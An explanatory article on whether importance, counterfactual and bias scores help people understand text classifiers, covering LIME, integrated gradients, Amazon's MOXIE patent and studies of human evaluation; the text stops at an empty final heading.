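# Do importance, counterfactual and bias scores help people understand a text classifier?

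## The three scores and what would count as understanding

A text classifier is a model that labels pieces of text, for example by marking a film review as positive or negative, a hotel review as genuine or fake, or an email as spam or harmless. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which convert the text to numbers and perform millions of multiplications on them to produce a label. Nobody can tell the reason for the label by reading the intermediate numbers. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable, have therefore written separate programs that summarise a classifier's behaviour. The person who asks for a summary, the requester, usually receives scores for individual tokens (words or parts of words).

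An importance score represents how much a token influenced the classifier's output on one text. A counterfactual score estimates which replacement for a token would change the label. A bias score estimates, over many texts, whether one word leads to a worse label than another in the same place. An Amazon system computes all three. Being able to compute a score doesn't show that it helps anyone understand the classifier. This is easiest to see with a classifier that needs no explanation.

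### A classifier small enough to read

An invented classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. It starts from a fixed value of 0.5, called the intercept, and adds a weight for each word on its list: +0.3 for "plot", −2.0 for "slow", +1.5 for "gripping". Words such as "the" and "was" have zero weight. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the sum $s$ into a probability that the review is positive, and the classifier labels the review positive if that probability is above one half. For "The plot was slow", the sum is 0.5 + 0.3 − 2.0 = −1.2, which gives a probability of 0.23 and a negative label.

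Deleting "slow" raises the probability from 0.23 to 0.69, and the difference, 0.46, is a reasonable measure of how much the word lowered it. "Plot" raised the probability by only 0.05, since it would have been 0.18 without that word. Software often displays these importance scores as coloured highlights, so a requester might see deep red on "slow" and very faint green on "plot". Replacing "slow" with "gripping" raises the probability to 0.91 and changes the label to positive, so "gripping" is the sort of replacement that a counterfactual score should pick out. The importance scores for the original sentence don't include "gripping", because they cover only the words in that sentence.

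Computing a bias score takes more text. Suppose the classifier also has a weight of −0.4 for "actress" and none for "actor". We run 200 sentences containing "actor" through it, then replace "actor" with "actress" and run them again. If 120 sentences are labelled positive the first time and 104 the second, the swap removes 16 positive labels, a drop of 8 percentage points. The swap lowers every sentence's sum by 0.4, but it changes the label only where the sum was between 0 and 0.4. In a set of very enthusiastic reviews, the same swap might not change any labels. A bias score therefore depends on both the classifier and the texts used to test it.

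### Importance scores for a neural network

These scores are unnecessary here because a short list of weights already describes the classifier completely. A neural network has no such list, so software has to approximate one from the network's inputs and outputs or from its internal calculations.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took the outside route with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME deletes words from the text at random, in thousands of combinations, and records the classifier's probability for each mutilated version. It gives more weight to versions that stay close to the original, and then fits a linear model, much like the invented classifier, with one weight per word and a cap on how many words may have one. The fit makes the following sum as small as possible:

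$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for version $z$, $g(z)$ is the linear model's estimate of that probability, and $\pi(z)$ is the closeness of $z$ to the original text. The fitted weights are the importance scores. In the invented example, the two words that matter can be present or absent in four combinations, with probabilities 0.62, 0.69, 0.18 and 0.23. A fit that counts all four equally gives −0.45 for "slow" and +0.06 for "plot". The result is a local explanation, which accounts for one output, whereas a global explanation describes the classifier's general behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the model fits the sampled versions and showing that measurement to the person who requested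 the explanation.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, works from the inside. Each token enters a network as a list of numbers. The method starts from a baseline $x'$ in which all those numbers are zero, a stand-in for no text at all, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. At each step it takes the gradient, the rate at which the output $F$ changes as each number changes. Each number's score is the average gradient along the way times the distance travelled:

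$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A token's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. Between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. The walk is necessary because if a word has raised the output to a level where it flattens out, the gradient at the text itself is zero, and a score based on that gradient alone would be zero too. By construction, the scores add up to the output on the text minus the output on the baseline. For "The plot was slow", the invented classifier's probability falls from 0.62 with no words to 0.23. Integrated gradients gives "slow" a score of −0.46 and "plot" a score of +0.07, which add up to the change of −0.39.

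So "plot" scores 0.05, 0.06 or 0.07 depending on the procedure, and none of these is a mistake, because each procedure measures something slightly different. The gap can be wide for less well-behaved functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Their method credits the whole change to the input that rose to 1, while a rival method, which averages over the possible orders of changing the inputs, credits half to each. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". They also prove that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a path, only theirs always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that proofs of this kind fix the class of method and the path in advance.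 A list of separate scores also can't show that "not" reverses "slow" in "not slow", and Sundararajan and colleagues say that they did not address interactions between inputs.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Suppose a program highlights any word found in a dictionary of negative words. In "The plot was slow" it would highlight "slow", which would be correct for the invented classifier. If the program were attached to a classifier that had picked up a quirk from its training data and labelled every review mentioning Tuesday as negative, it would still highlight "slow", and most requesters would find that convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. They suggest that the worst case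 may be one where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but false account of how the model reached it.

An implausible explanation can be valuable because it can expose a flaw in the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier was relying on a coincidental pattern in the collection, which its high accuracy had concealed.

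A requester's approval therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model. Researchers have to test faithfulness on the classifier itself. The most common test is erasure, in which they delete the tokens with the highest scores and check that the output changes, or delete those with the lowest scores and check that it stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to the equivalent test on images, because a picture with altered pixels may look unlike anything in the training data and the output may change for that reason alone. The same problem may affect sentences with deleted tokens, which LIME uses to compute its scores. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any compact explanation to be perfectly faithful, and they ask researchers to measure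 how faithful an explanation is instead of looking for counterexamples.

A separate question is whether an explanation is useful, meaning that it lets the requester do something they could not do before. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to accept the answers with coloured words, and their decisions would improve, even though the colours would not show how the classifier reached its output. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a neural network is perfectly faithful but useless.

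Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, note that people can misread even an entirely faithful score. Researchers commonly intend a high score to mean that changing that token would change the classifier's output more than changing a low-scoring one. A reader may instead take the highlights as a summary of the review, or discount a highlighted comma because no person would care about it. Three questions therefore need separate evidence: whether the score is true of the classifier, whether readers interpret it as intended, and whether they can then do anything new.

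### Ways of testing an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the possible tests by who takes part and what they do. An application-grounded evaluation gives real users their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. It is slow and expensive, but it directly tests what the system is for. A human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few words receive a score. Erasure is also functionally grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that a type of explanation works. For text, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural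 NLP* (2021), researchers seldom run evaluations on real tasks, so most evidence about readers comes from simplified ones.

In forward simulation, a person predicts the classifier's output on a given input. This tests whether they have learned how the classifier behaves, as long as they can't get the right answers another way. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person sees an explanation of the same input they are tested on. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that this often reveals the answer, since LIME's output includes a predicted probability. They instead show people explanations for one set of texts and test them on another. They also measure each person's accuracy before showing any explanations, and choose texts so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. Otherwise, someone could score well by judging the reviews correctly and ignoring the classifier.

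In counterfactual simulation, a person reasons about a changed input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person says what would have to change to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal make the change themselves and have the person predict the result, which is easier to run at scale. This measures whether someone understands what the output depends on. Importance scores help less with this task than they seem to. A requester who knows that "slow" scored −0.46 can tell that removing it will help, but if the experimenter replaces it with "gripping", the requester doesn't know how much weight "gripping" has.

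In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ask participants to rewrite a text to lower the classifier's confidence in its label, and measure understanding by how far that confidence falls. They argue that this measure is finer-grained than having participants guess the label, because a person may have no idea how dozens of words combine into one output but still know two or three that push it in a certain direction.

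*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats such simulation tests as a special case of testing faithfulness and then uses them to measure usefulness. Both uses are reasonable. If people who see explanations predict a classifier's outputs on new texts better than a control group that does the same task without them, they have presumably learned something true about the classifier. Failure is harder to interpret, because the scores may have been false, misread, or forgotten by the time of the test.

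An error-catching test comes closer to ordinary use. The person sees the system's answer with its explanation and decides whether to accept it, and the experimenter counts how many wrong answers the person rejects. Success shows that the explanation helps, though Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation marks would also pass. Self-rating is the easiest test to run. Hase and Bansal, for example, asked people "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" and had them answer on a seven-point scale. The answers measure plausibility, and perhaps also the raters' goodwill.

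These measures can disagree. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a mock AI that judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of a plate of food. It was wrong a quarter of the time. As an explanation, it showed either pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred and trusted the pictures. People who had to make the decision themselves, with the AI's advice, preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but caught more of the AI's errors with the pictures.

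Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, found a similar split in chess lessons. Online workers practised puzzles with recommended moves and got no explanation, an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") or an informative one that named the tactic. The groups' ratings afterwards did not differ significantly. On later puzzles without help, the informative group averaged 0.129 on a score for speed and economy of moves, against 0.102 for the group with empty explanations. This evidence is limited. The group without any explanation averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from the informative group's score, and the analysis dropped 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. The experimenters also wrote the explanations by hand. Still, Shymanski and colleagues have a good case for including a group with empty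 explanations in such experiments, because comparing an explanation with none cannot show whether its content or its mere presence made the difference.

Experiments with people take time, so some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that a model in this role can predict the classifier's output without using the explanation.

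### How often anyone checks

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people. Three readers checked each of these and found that 128 reported a human study, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts. It also looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not for the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%.

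Narrower counts give higher figures for user evaluation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences, and reports that one in five evaluated it with users while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model read 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between 11% and 56% is too large for such errors to explain.

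A study with human participants can still be a poor evaluation. Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many amounted to asking participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had worked with feature attribution, the family that includes importance scores, and 44% said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

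## Amazon's text-classifier interpreter and its importance scores

Amazon's US patent 11,842,159, *Interpreting a text classifier*, describes a system that computes importance, counterfactual and bias scores. Amazon filed the application in March 2021 and received the patent in December 2023. The three inventors presented the underlying method at a workshop in June 2021, in *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words* (Kumar, Dixit and Shah, 2021). They named it MOXIE, for "modeling context-sensitive influence of words", and gave its equations and experiments.

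Amazon states in the patent that the scores give the requester "better insight into how the model to be interpreted works". Neither the patent nor the paper reports a test of this with users. The patent contains no experiments, and none of the paper's experiments had people read the scores.

### From request to scores

A customer stores a text classifier on Amazon's cloud service, then sends a request that names the classifier, supplies a text and lists the kinds of score to compute. The request can also specify a vocabulary of replacement words, or include a sound file for speech-recognition software to transcribe. A front-end program fetches the classifier from storage and passes it to the interpreter. The interpreter masks a word by replacing it with a placeholder, then runs the classifier on both the original and the masked text. A second model supplies whatever else the scores require.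 The front end then returns the scores as numbers or in a sentence.

In Amazon's example, a requester asks which words the classifier found negative and learns that "couldn't" had the highest negative influence. The requester can then ask what would change the label, and the system suggests replacing "couldn't" with "could" or "didn't" with "did". The requester can also ask whether the classifier is generally biased against a trait or social group. The inventors offer all three kinds of score because they think earlier methods give users importance scores but no next step. A user may want to know how a word would affect the classification of other texts, or how other words would affect it in the same position. The broadest legal claim would also cover a service that returned only one of the three kinds of score.

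The sentence about better insight comes right after the step in which the requester receives the scores. Amazon doesn't describe what the requester does with them or how to tell whether insight has improved. This is normal for a patent, since US law requires an applicant to explain how to make and use an invention but not to run a user study. Any evidence of better insight has to come from the paper.

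### A second model that imitates the classifier

Kumar and colleagues call the classifier the teacher model and train a student model to imitate it. The teacher has two parts. A large network, $M$, converts a text $x$ into a representation $z$, which is a list of several hundred numbers. A small final layer, $C$, converts $z$ into one score per label, and the teacher predicts the label with the highest score. If the text ends in "very, very slow", masking "slow" makes $M$ produce a different representation, $z'$. The difference $z - z'$ is what "slow" contributed in that text.

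The student model estimates this difference from two ingredients. One network, the context processor $A_C$, converts the masked text into a list of numbers $z_c$. Another, the token processor $A_T$, converts the word "slow" on its own into a list $z_t$. A combination layer, $A_M$, merges the two into an estimate $r$, and training adjusts all three components to make the following error as small as possible:

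$$\lVert z-(z'+r)\rVert^2, \qquad r = A_M(z_c, z_t)$$

If training succeeds, adding $r$ to $z'$ gives something close to $z$, and passing $z'+r$ through the teacher's final layer gives the teacher's label.

The invented film-review classifier can be split into a representation, which is the sum of the word weights, and a final layer, which adds the intercept of 0.5 and applies the logistic function. For "The plot was slow", $z$ is 0.3 − 2.0 = −1.7. Masking "slow" leaves $z' = 0.3$, so a perfect student would produce $r = -2.0$, the word's weight. In a neural network, the contribution of "slow" depends on the words around it, so the student needs a context processor as well as a token processor.

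Kumar and colleagues built both processors from RoBERTa-base, a general-purpose language model. They trained it further on SST-2, a standard collection of 67,349 texts from film reviews. They masked whole phrases as well as single words so that the system could score phrases too. Each training run took about six hours.

The researchers deliberately kept the combination layer shallow. It takes the sum, difference and product of $z_c$ and $z_t$, position by position, and passes them through two simple layers. This saves computation when someone wants to try many words in one place. The researchers' vocabulary contains 7,534 nouns, so trying each one in a sentence would normally take 7,534 runs of the classifier. MOXIE runs the token processor on the whole vocabulary once, in advance, and stores the results. A new text then needs one run of the classifier with the word masked, one run of the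 context processor, and 7,534 passes through the small combination layer. The same method can test one new word in thousands of stored contexts.

The student is faster, but it can more easily miss a subtle interaction between a replacement word and its context because the two meet only in the small combination layer. In the classifier, every word can affect the processing of every other word through many layers.

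### The influence score

MOXIE offers two kinds of importance score. To compute the first, the influence score, it passes $r$ alone through the teacher's final layer and applies softmax, which turns label scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It then rescales the probability of the positive label, $\hat{s}$, to a range from −1 to 1, so that the sign gives the direction of the influence and the size gives its strength. Both the paper and the patent print the formula for this step as $s = 2\hat{s}+1$, which must be a misprint, since it would give scores between 1 and 3. The formula $s = 2\hat{s}-1$ gives the stated range and fits the published scores, such as −0.99 for "bleak" in "unflinchingly bleak and desperate".

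A second problem remains after this correction. The final layer adds an intercept for each label. If a word contributes nothing, $r$ is zero and only the intercepts $b_+$ and $b_-$ are left:

$$s = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(b_+-b_-)}}-1$$

This is zero only if the two intercepts are equal. In the invented classifier they differ by 0.5, and a perfect student would give these scores:

| Word | Contribution $r$ | Probability from $r$ alone | Influence score |
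|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −2.0 | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| actress | −0.4 | 0.52 | +0.05 |
| was | 0 | 0.62 | +0.24 |
| plot | +0.3 | 0.69 | +0.38 |

The word "was" has no effect on the classifier but scores +0.24. "Actress" makes a positive label less likely, yet its score is positive. Leaving the intercepts out of the calculation would fix both problems.

The fault is probably small in the classifiers Kumar and colleagues trained. Such intercepts usually start at or near zero, and about 3,200 updates at the paper's learning rate of 0.00002 could move each by only about 0.06. But a customer of the patented service could bring any classifier, and one trained mostly on positive texts might well have a large intercept.

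One of Amazon's legal claims also differs from the description. It applies softmax to the overall representation, $z'+r$, instead of to $r$. With a perfect student, $z'+r$ equals $z$ whichever word is masked, so every word in a text would get the same score. The claim requires "at least" this operation, so it allows a further step that would give words different scores, such as subtracting the result for the masked text, but the version in the paper works without one.

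### The unlike ratio

The other importance score, the unlike ratio, has a more concrete meaning. It estimates what share of the words in a vocabulary would change the label if they replaced the word in question:

$$u = \frac{\text{number of replacement words that change the label}}{\text{number of replacement words tried}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the rest of the text determines the label, while a ratio close to 1 means that almost any other word would have changed it. Kumar and colleagues only replace a word with others of the same part of speech, such as a noun with another noun.

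One example is a sarcastic review, "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did", which the classifier wrongly labels positive. (The Iditarod is a long-distance sled-dog race in Alaska.) The unlike ratio of "for" is 78.48%, or 62 of the 79 prepositions in the vocabulary. For "did" it is 63.26%, or 1,739 of 2,749 verbs. These are the student's estimates, and confirming them would require running the classifier once for each word.

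The printed equation for this ratio seems to contain another error. It adds the replacement's contribution to $z$, which already includes the original word, instead of $z'$, which excludes it. In "The plot was slow", replacing "slow" with a word of zero weight should make the label positive, because the remaining sum is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The printed equation would still count "slow", so the sum would be −1.2 and the label would stay negative. Elsewhere in the paper, the student's predictions start from $z'$, so the error may be only in the printed equation.

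A requester also needs to know which vocabulary the system used. The list of conjunctions has 12 words, so each one can change the ratio by 8 percentage points, while each noun can change it by only about a hundredth of a point. Every replacement counts equally, even if it makes the sentence nonsensical.

The choice of score matters a good deal. The three highest-scoring words in the sled-dog review are "did", "lasts" and "it" under LIME, "days", "like" and "the" under the influence score, and "for", "did" and "like" under the unlike ratio. LIME and the influence score have no word in common. In another misclassified text, "holden caulfield did it better", the final full stop has an influence score of 0.93, nearly as high as the 0.97 for "better". An intercept of the size estimated above couldn't produce that number. The requester can't tell from the score alone whether the full stop shifts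 the classifier's representation that far, which is possible in a neural network, or whether the student is wrong about it.

### How closely the student matches the classifier

Kumar and colleagues measured the student's accuracy on 1,821 film-review texts held out from its training. They masked each word in turn, had the student estimate its contribution, and compared the resulting label with the classifier's label for the full text. A text counted as correct only if the labels agreed for every word. With RoBERTa-base as the classifier, the student was correct on 89.24% of texts.

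The reported baseline for this figure is 78.64%, the share of texts that still pass when the student's contribution $r$ is left out and the label comes from the masked text alone. For nearly four texts in five, then, masking any single word leaves the classifier's label unchanged. *Double Trouble* (2021) includes a typical case, "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", which a classifier labels positive with a confidence of 1.0 whichever word is missing. Either "enormously" or "entertaining" is enough without the other.

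So the student can gain only on the remaining 21.36% of texts (about 389), where at least one word is decisive. Its net gain is about 193 texts, or half of these. The results for three other classifiers are similar, with gains of between 7 and 14 percentage points. This is good evidence that the student has learned something about how words interact with their contexts. But the number of texts where it fails for at least one word is still about half the number with a decisive word, and texts with a decisive word are the ones where a requester would most want to know which word it was.

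Agreement on labels is also a coarse test of an importance score, because any $r$ that leaves $z'+r$ on the correct side of the boundary between positive and negative will pass, even if it is twice as large as it should be. The system already computes $z$ and $z'$ by running the classifier on the full and the masked text, and $r$ is an estimate of $z - z'$. Kumar and colleagues could therefore have run a stricter test by comparing each influence score with the score computed from the exact difference, but they report no such comparison. A requester could also use the exact difference for words that are already in the text, and would need the student only for questions about words that are not.

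The researchers also tested the importance scores on the 49 texts that the classifier had labelled wrongly in a separate set of 872. For each text, they masked words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and reran the classifier until the label changed or they reached a limit. Better scores should correct more texts with fewer masked words. Both of MOXIE's scores, influence scores and unlike ratios, beat random scores. Influence scores did worse than LIME. Unlike ratios were competitive with LIME, as was a hybrid that used influence scores when the unlike ratios were uninformative.

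Kumar and colleagues point out that this test favours LIME, which learns from altered versions of the text in question, whereas MOXIE's student learned only from the training texts. This is a fair point about the influence score. But the unlike ratio also uses $z'$, the classifier's representation of the text with one word masked, and the test begins by masking one word. This may partly explain why the ratio did better. With only 49 texts, each one accounts for 2 percentage points, so small differences between the methods mean little.

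### The argument from testable predictions

The paper gives a principled reason for running tests like these instead of asking people what they think of the scores. It argues that most importance scores come from a heuristic, such as a gradient or a simple model fitted near one text. If LIME gives "did" a score of 0.24, it is hard to name an observation that would show the score to be wrong. Someone who didn't understand the classifier now doesn't understand the program that scores its words either.

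By contrast, MOXIE's other outputs can be checked against the classifier. If the system predicts that replacing "slow" with "enjoyable" will change the label, anyone with access to the classifier can make the replacement and see whether it does. Kumar and colleagues ran such checks for bias and for replacement words. In the median case, 90% of the top suggested replacements changed the label. Engineers can also measure the student's overall error rate on unseen texts and improve the student as they would any other model. Kumar and colleagues claim that MOXIE's faithfulness can be measured and that a perfectly trained student would deserve complete trust, but not that MOXIE is faithful by design.

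They also cite Jacovi and Goldberg for the view that human judgement should not decide whether a score is faithful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) supports this view with an experiment on saliency methods, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a network. Many of these methods produced nearly the same highlights after the experimenters replaced everything the network had learned with random numbers. The highlights followed the edges of objects, which people also find important, so human judges could easily have approved them even though they contained almost no information about the network.

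This view has become more common since 2021. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about how a model works must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed a near-successor to MOXIE in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They removed parts of a language model's input, recorded how its answer changed, and trained a second model to predict the change and describe it in words. The measured change is the training target, much as $z$ is for MOXIE's student.

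The argument is right about replacement words and bias, but it applies less well to importance scores, which Kumar and colleagues themselves call "hard to evaluate". An influence score of 0.93 for a full stop does not predict any label, whereas an unlike ratio is a prediction that anyone can check by running the classifier enough times. The older methods are also somewhat more testable than the argument implies. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on small classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so that the right answer was known, and LIME found more than 90% of those words.

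A model can also match a classifier's labels without sharing its reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg call the rate at which one model reproduces another's decisions fidelity. They note that treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assumes that two models decide alike only if they reason alike, and they leave open whether that is true. Lee and colleagues imagine training texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A part of a network that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "male" would behave identically on those texts but differently on others. MOXIE's student was tested only on film reviews from the collection that supplied its training texts, so a requester who wants to know how the same classifier treats hotel reviews would need a new test.

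### From a tested score to a better-informed requester

Even if the student were perfect and every score true, the statement in the patent would still need further evidence, because it is about the requester. The argument from testable predictions shows how to check whether a score is true of the classifier, but not whether a reader correctly understands an unlike ratio of 63% or can do anything new after reading it.

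Jacovi and Goldberg's warning doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to faithfulness. In the same list of guidelines, they call the user's performance important for judging whether an explanation is useful, and the final measure for systems that assist human decisions. Leavitt and Morcos, who make the strongest general case for falsifiable claims, criticize the field for running too few controlled experiments with people. They cite one study in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers and another in which the maps helped only weakly. "The requester has better insight" is a falsifiable claim, so by the authors' own standard it should be tested.

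Doshi-Velez and Kim accept tests without people when a method is not yet mature, which could justify the lack of a human study in a workshop paper. But they also ask that an evaluation match the claimed contribution. The paper's experiments match its own claim that MOXIE makes efficient and testable predictions, but not the patent's broader claim. Amazon is not unusual in this. Suh and colleagues left workshop papers out of their count of human studies, but among the papers they read that had no such study, they often found an implied claim that an explanation was obviously clear because it was short or in plain language.

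True information can fail to help even a capable reader. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system a transcript of a language model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to estimate whether the edit would alter the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never how the feature affected the behaviour. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The result doesn't transfer directly to MOXIE, because the reader was an AI system and the tools did not produce word scores. But it does show why designers can't assume from the content of a tool's output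 that it will help readers.

Karvonen and colleagues also concede that predicting the effect of an edit is "not useful in itself", because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result. A requester who wonders about one word in one review can do the same. MOXIE's practical advantage is in searching thousands of words or texts, so a fair test of insight would have to include such a search.

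Such a test can be simple. In a paper that Kumar and colleagues cite, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier. Every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions and asked how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Twelve mentioned the snow. After the students saw which parts of each picture LIME picked out, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same pictures a second time, since no comparison group did so without explanations. A version for MOXIE could plant a misleading word in a set of reviews, let half the participants query the scores, and give the other half the same amount of time with the classifier alone.

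## Replacement words that change the label

A requester who knows that "couldn't" counted most towards a negative label may next ask what would have made the label positive. In Amazon's example, the system's answer is to replace "couldn't" with "could".

### Searching the stored vocabulary

Suppose the text is "I couldn't follow the plot", with "couldn't" masked. For each word $w$ in the vocabulary, the student's combination layer merges the context $z_c$ with the stored numbers for that word, $z_w$, to estimate what the word would contribute. The system adds this estimate to $z'$, and the classifier's final layer turns the sum into a predicted label:

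$$\hat{y}(w)=C\big(z'+A_M(z_c,z_w)\big)$$

The word $w$ is a candidate if it changes the predicted label. Kumar and colleagues try only words of the same part of speech, rank the candidates by how improbable the original label becomes, and keep the top ten. Their published examples include replacing "tedious" with "heart-breaking" in "a sometimes tedious film", and "slow" with "enjoyable" in "it's slow – very, very slow".

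Their experiments could not have replaced "couldn't" with "could". The software they used splits "couldn't" into "could" and "n't", and each replacement exchanges one token for another, so it cannot remove "n't". The patent allows a mask to cover several tokens, which would make this replacement possible.

The step-by-step procedure in the paper's appendix also leaves out $z'$ and applies the final layer to the word's estimated contribution alone. In the invented film-review classifier, replacing "slow" in "The plot was slow" with a word of weight −0.6 gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2 and a positive label. Without the 0.3 from "plot", the sum is −0.1, and the search would miss the word. The main text describes the full calculation, so the omission may be a misprint.

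### What the 90% measures

Kumar and colleagues ran the search on 872 film-review texts. It found candidates in 580 of them, across 1,823 contexts. A context is a text with one particular word masked. They tried up to ten of the proposed replacements in each context and ran the classifier on the resulting texts. In the median context, 90% of the replacements changed the label.

They call this better than chance but don't say what chance would be. Where a label depends on one word, almost any replacement may change it. The student estimates that 63% of verbs would do so in place of "did" in the sled-dog review. In most contexts, the share is probably much smaller. Before the cut to ten, the median number of candidates was 72, which is about 2% of the 3,394 adjectives in the vocabulary and 1% of the 7,534 nouns. If words that change the label are about that rare, a random choice would nearly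 always fail, and 90% is a good result.

Keeping only the student's ten most confident proposals makes a large difference, because they are much more reliable than the rest. Median accuracy over all candidates was only 63%, and at that rate about 26 of 72 proposals would be wrong.

Both percentages measure precision, the share of proposals that are right. They don't measure recall, the share of all label-changing words that the search finds:

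$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{proposals that change the label}}{\text{proposals checked}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{proposals that change the label}}{\text{all words that would change it}}$$

If 200 adjectives would change a label and the student proposes ten, nine of them correctly, precision is 90% and recall is 4.5%. Kumar and colleagues also left out every context without a candidate. In 292 texts, the student found no candidate for any word, and Kumar and colleagues don't report checking whether the classifier agreed. If the texts average about 18 words, the student found no candidate for nearly nine words in ten.

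This matters because a requester who gets an empty answer will probably conclude that no single replacement can change the label, which the test does not support. A research team could measure recall by trying every noun in the vocabulary in 50 contexts. This would take about 377,000 runs of the classifier, which is manageable for a research project but too many for answering one customer's question.

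### Small, natural and varied

Changing the label is only the minimum requirement for a rewrite. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that rewrites sentences and sets four requirements for its output. A rewrite should stay close to the original, so that a reader can see what made the difference. It should be fluent, meaning grammatical and sensible. Users should be able to control what kind of change the program makes, and the rewrites should differ from one another. Psychology gives some support for requiring fluency, since people who imagine how things might have gone prefer alternatives that could easily have happened.

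MOXIE makes only one replacement, which keeps the change small, but matching the part of speech does little to keep the sentence natural. If "enjoyable" replaces one "slow" in "it's slow – very, very slow", the other "slow" remains and the review contradicts itself. The classifier's label for such a sentence is weak evidence of how it treats real reviews.

These requirements also conflict. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models rewrite texts to change a classifier's label, then measured how often the label changed and how similar in meaning the rewrite was to the original. When they asked Qwen3-32B for minimal edits to news articles, the label changed 16% of the time and similarity was 0.86, where 1 is identical in meaning. When they let it try again with several kinds of feedback, the label changed 97.5% of the time, but similarity fell to 0.47. With so much of an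 article altered, a reader can hardly tell which change mattered. This was an extreme case, and on average their method lowered similarity by only about 5%.

The requester may not care about closeness. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which draws on a study of 41 people in realistic credit-application scenarios, points out that a change that looks small to a system's designer may still take the applicant a lot of effort. A requester who only wants to understand a text classifier doesn't have to make that effort. They need a replacement that helps them understand something about the classifier's other decisions.

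### Two replacements, two lessons

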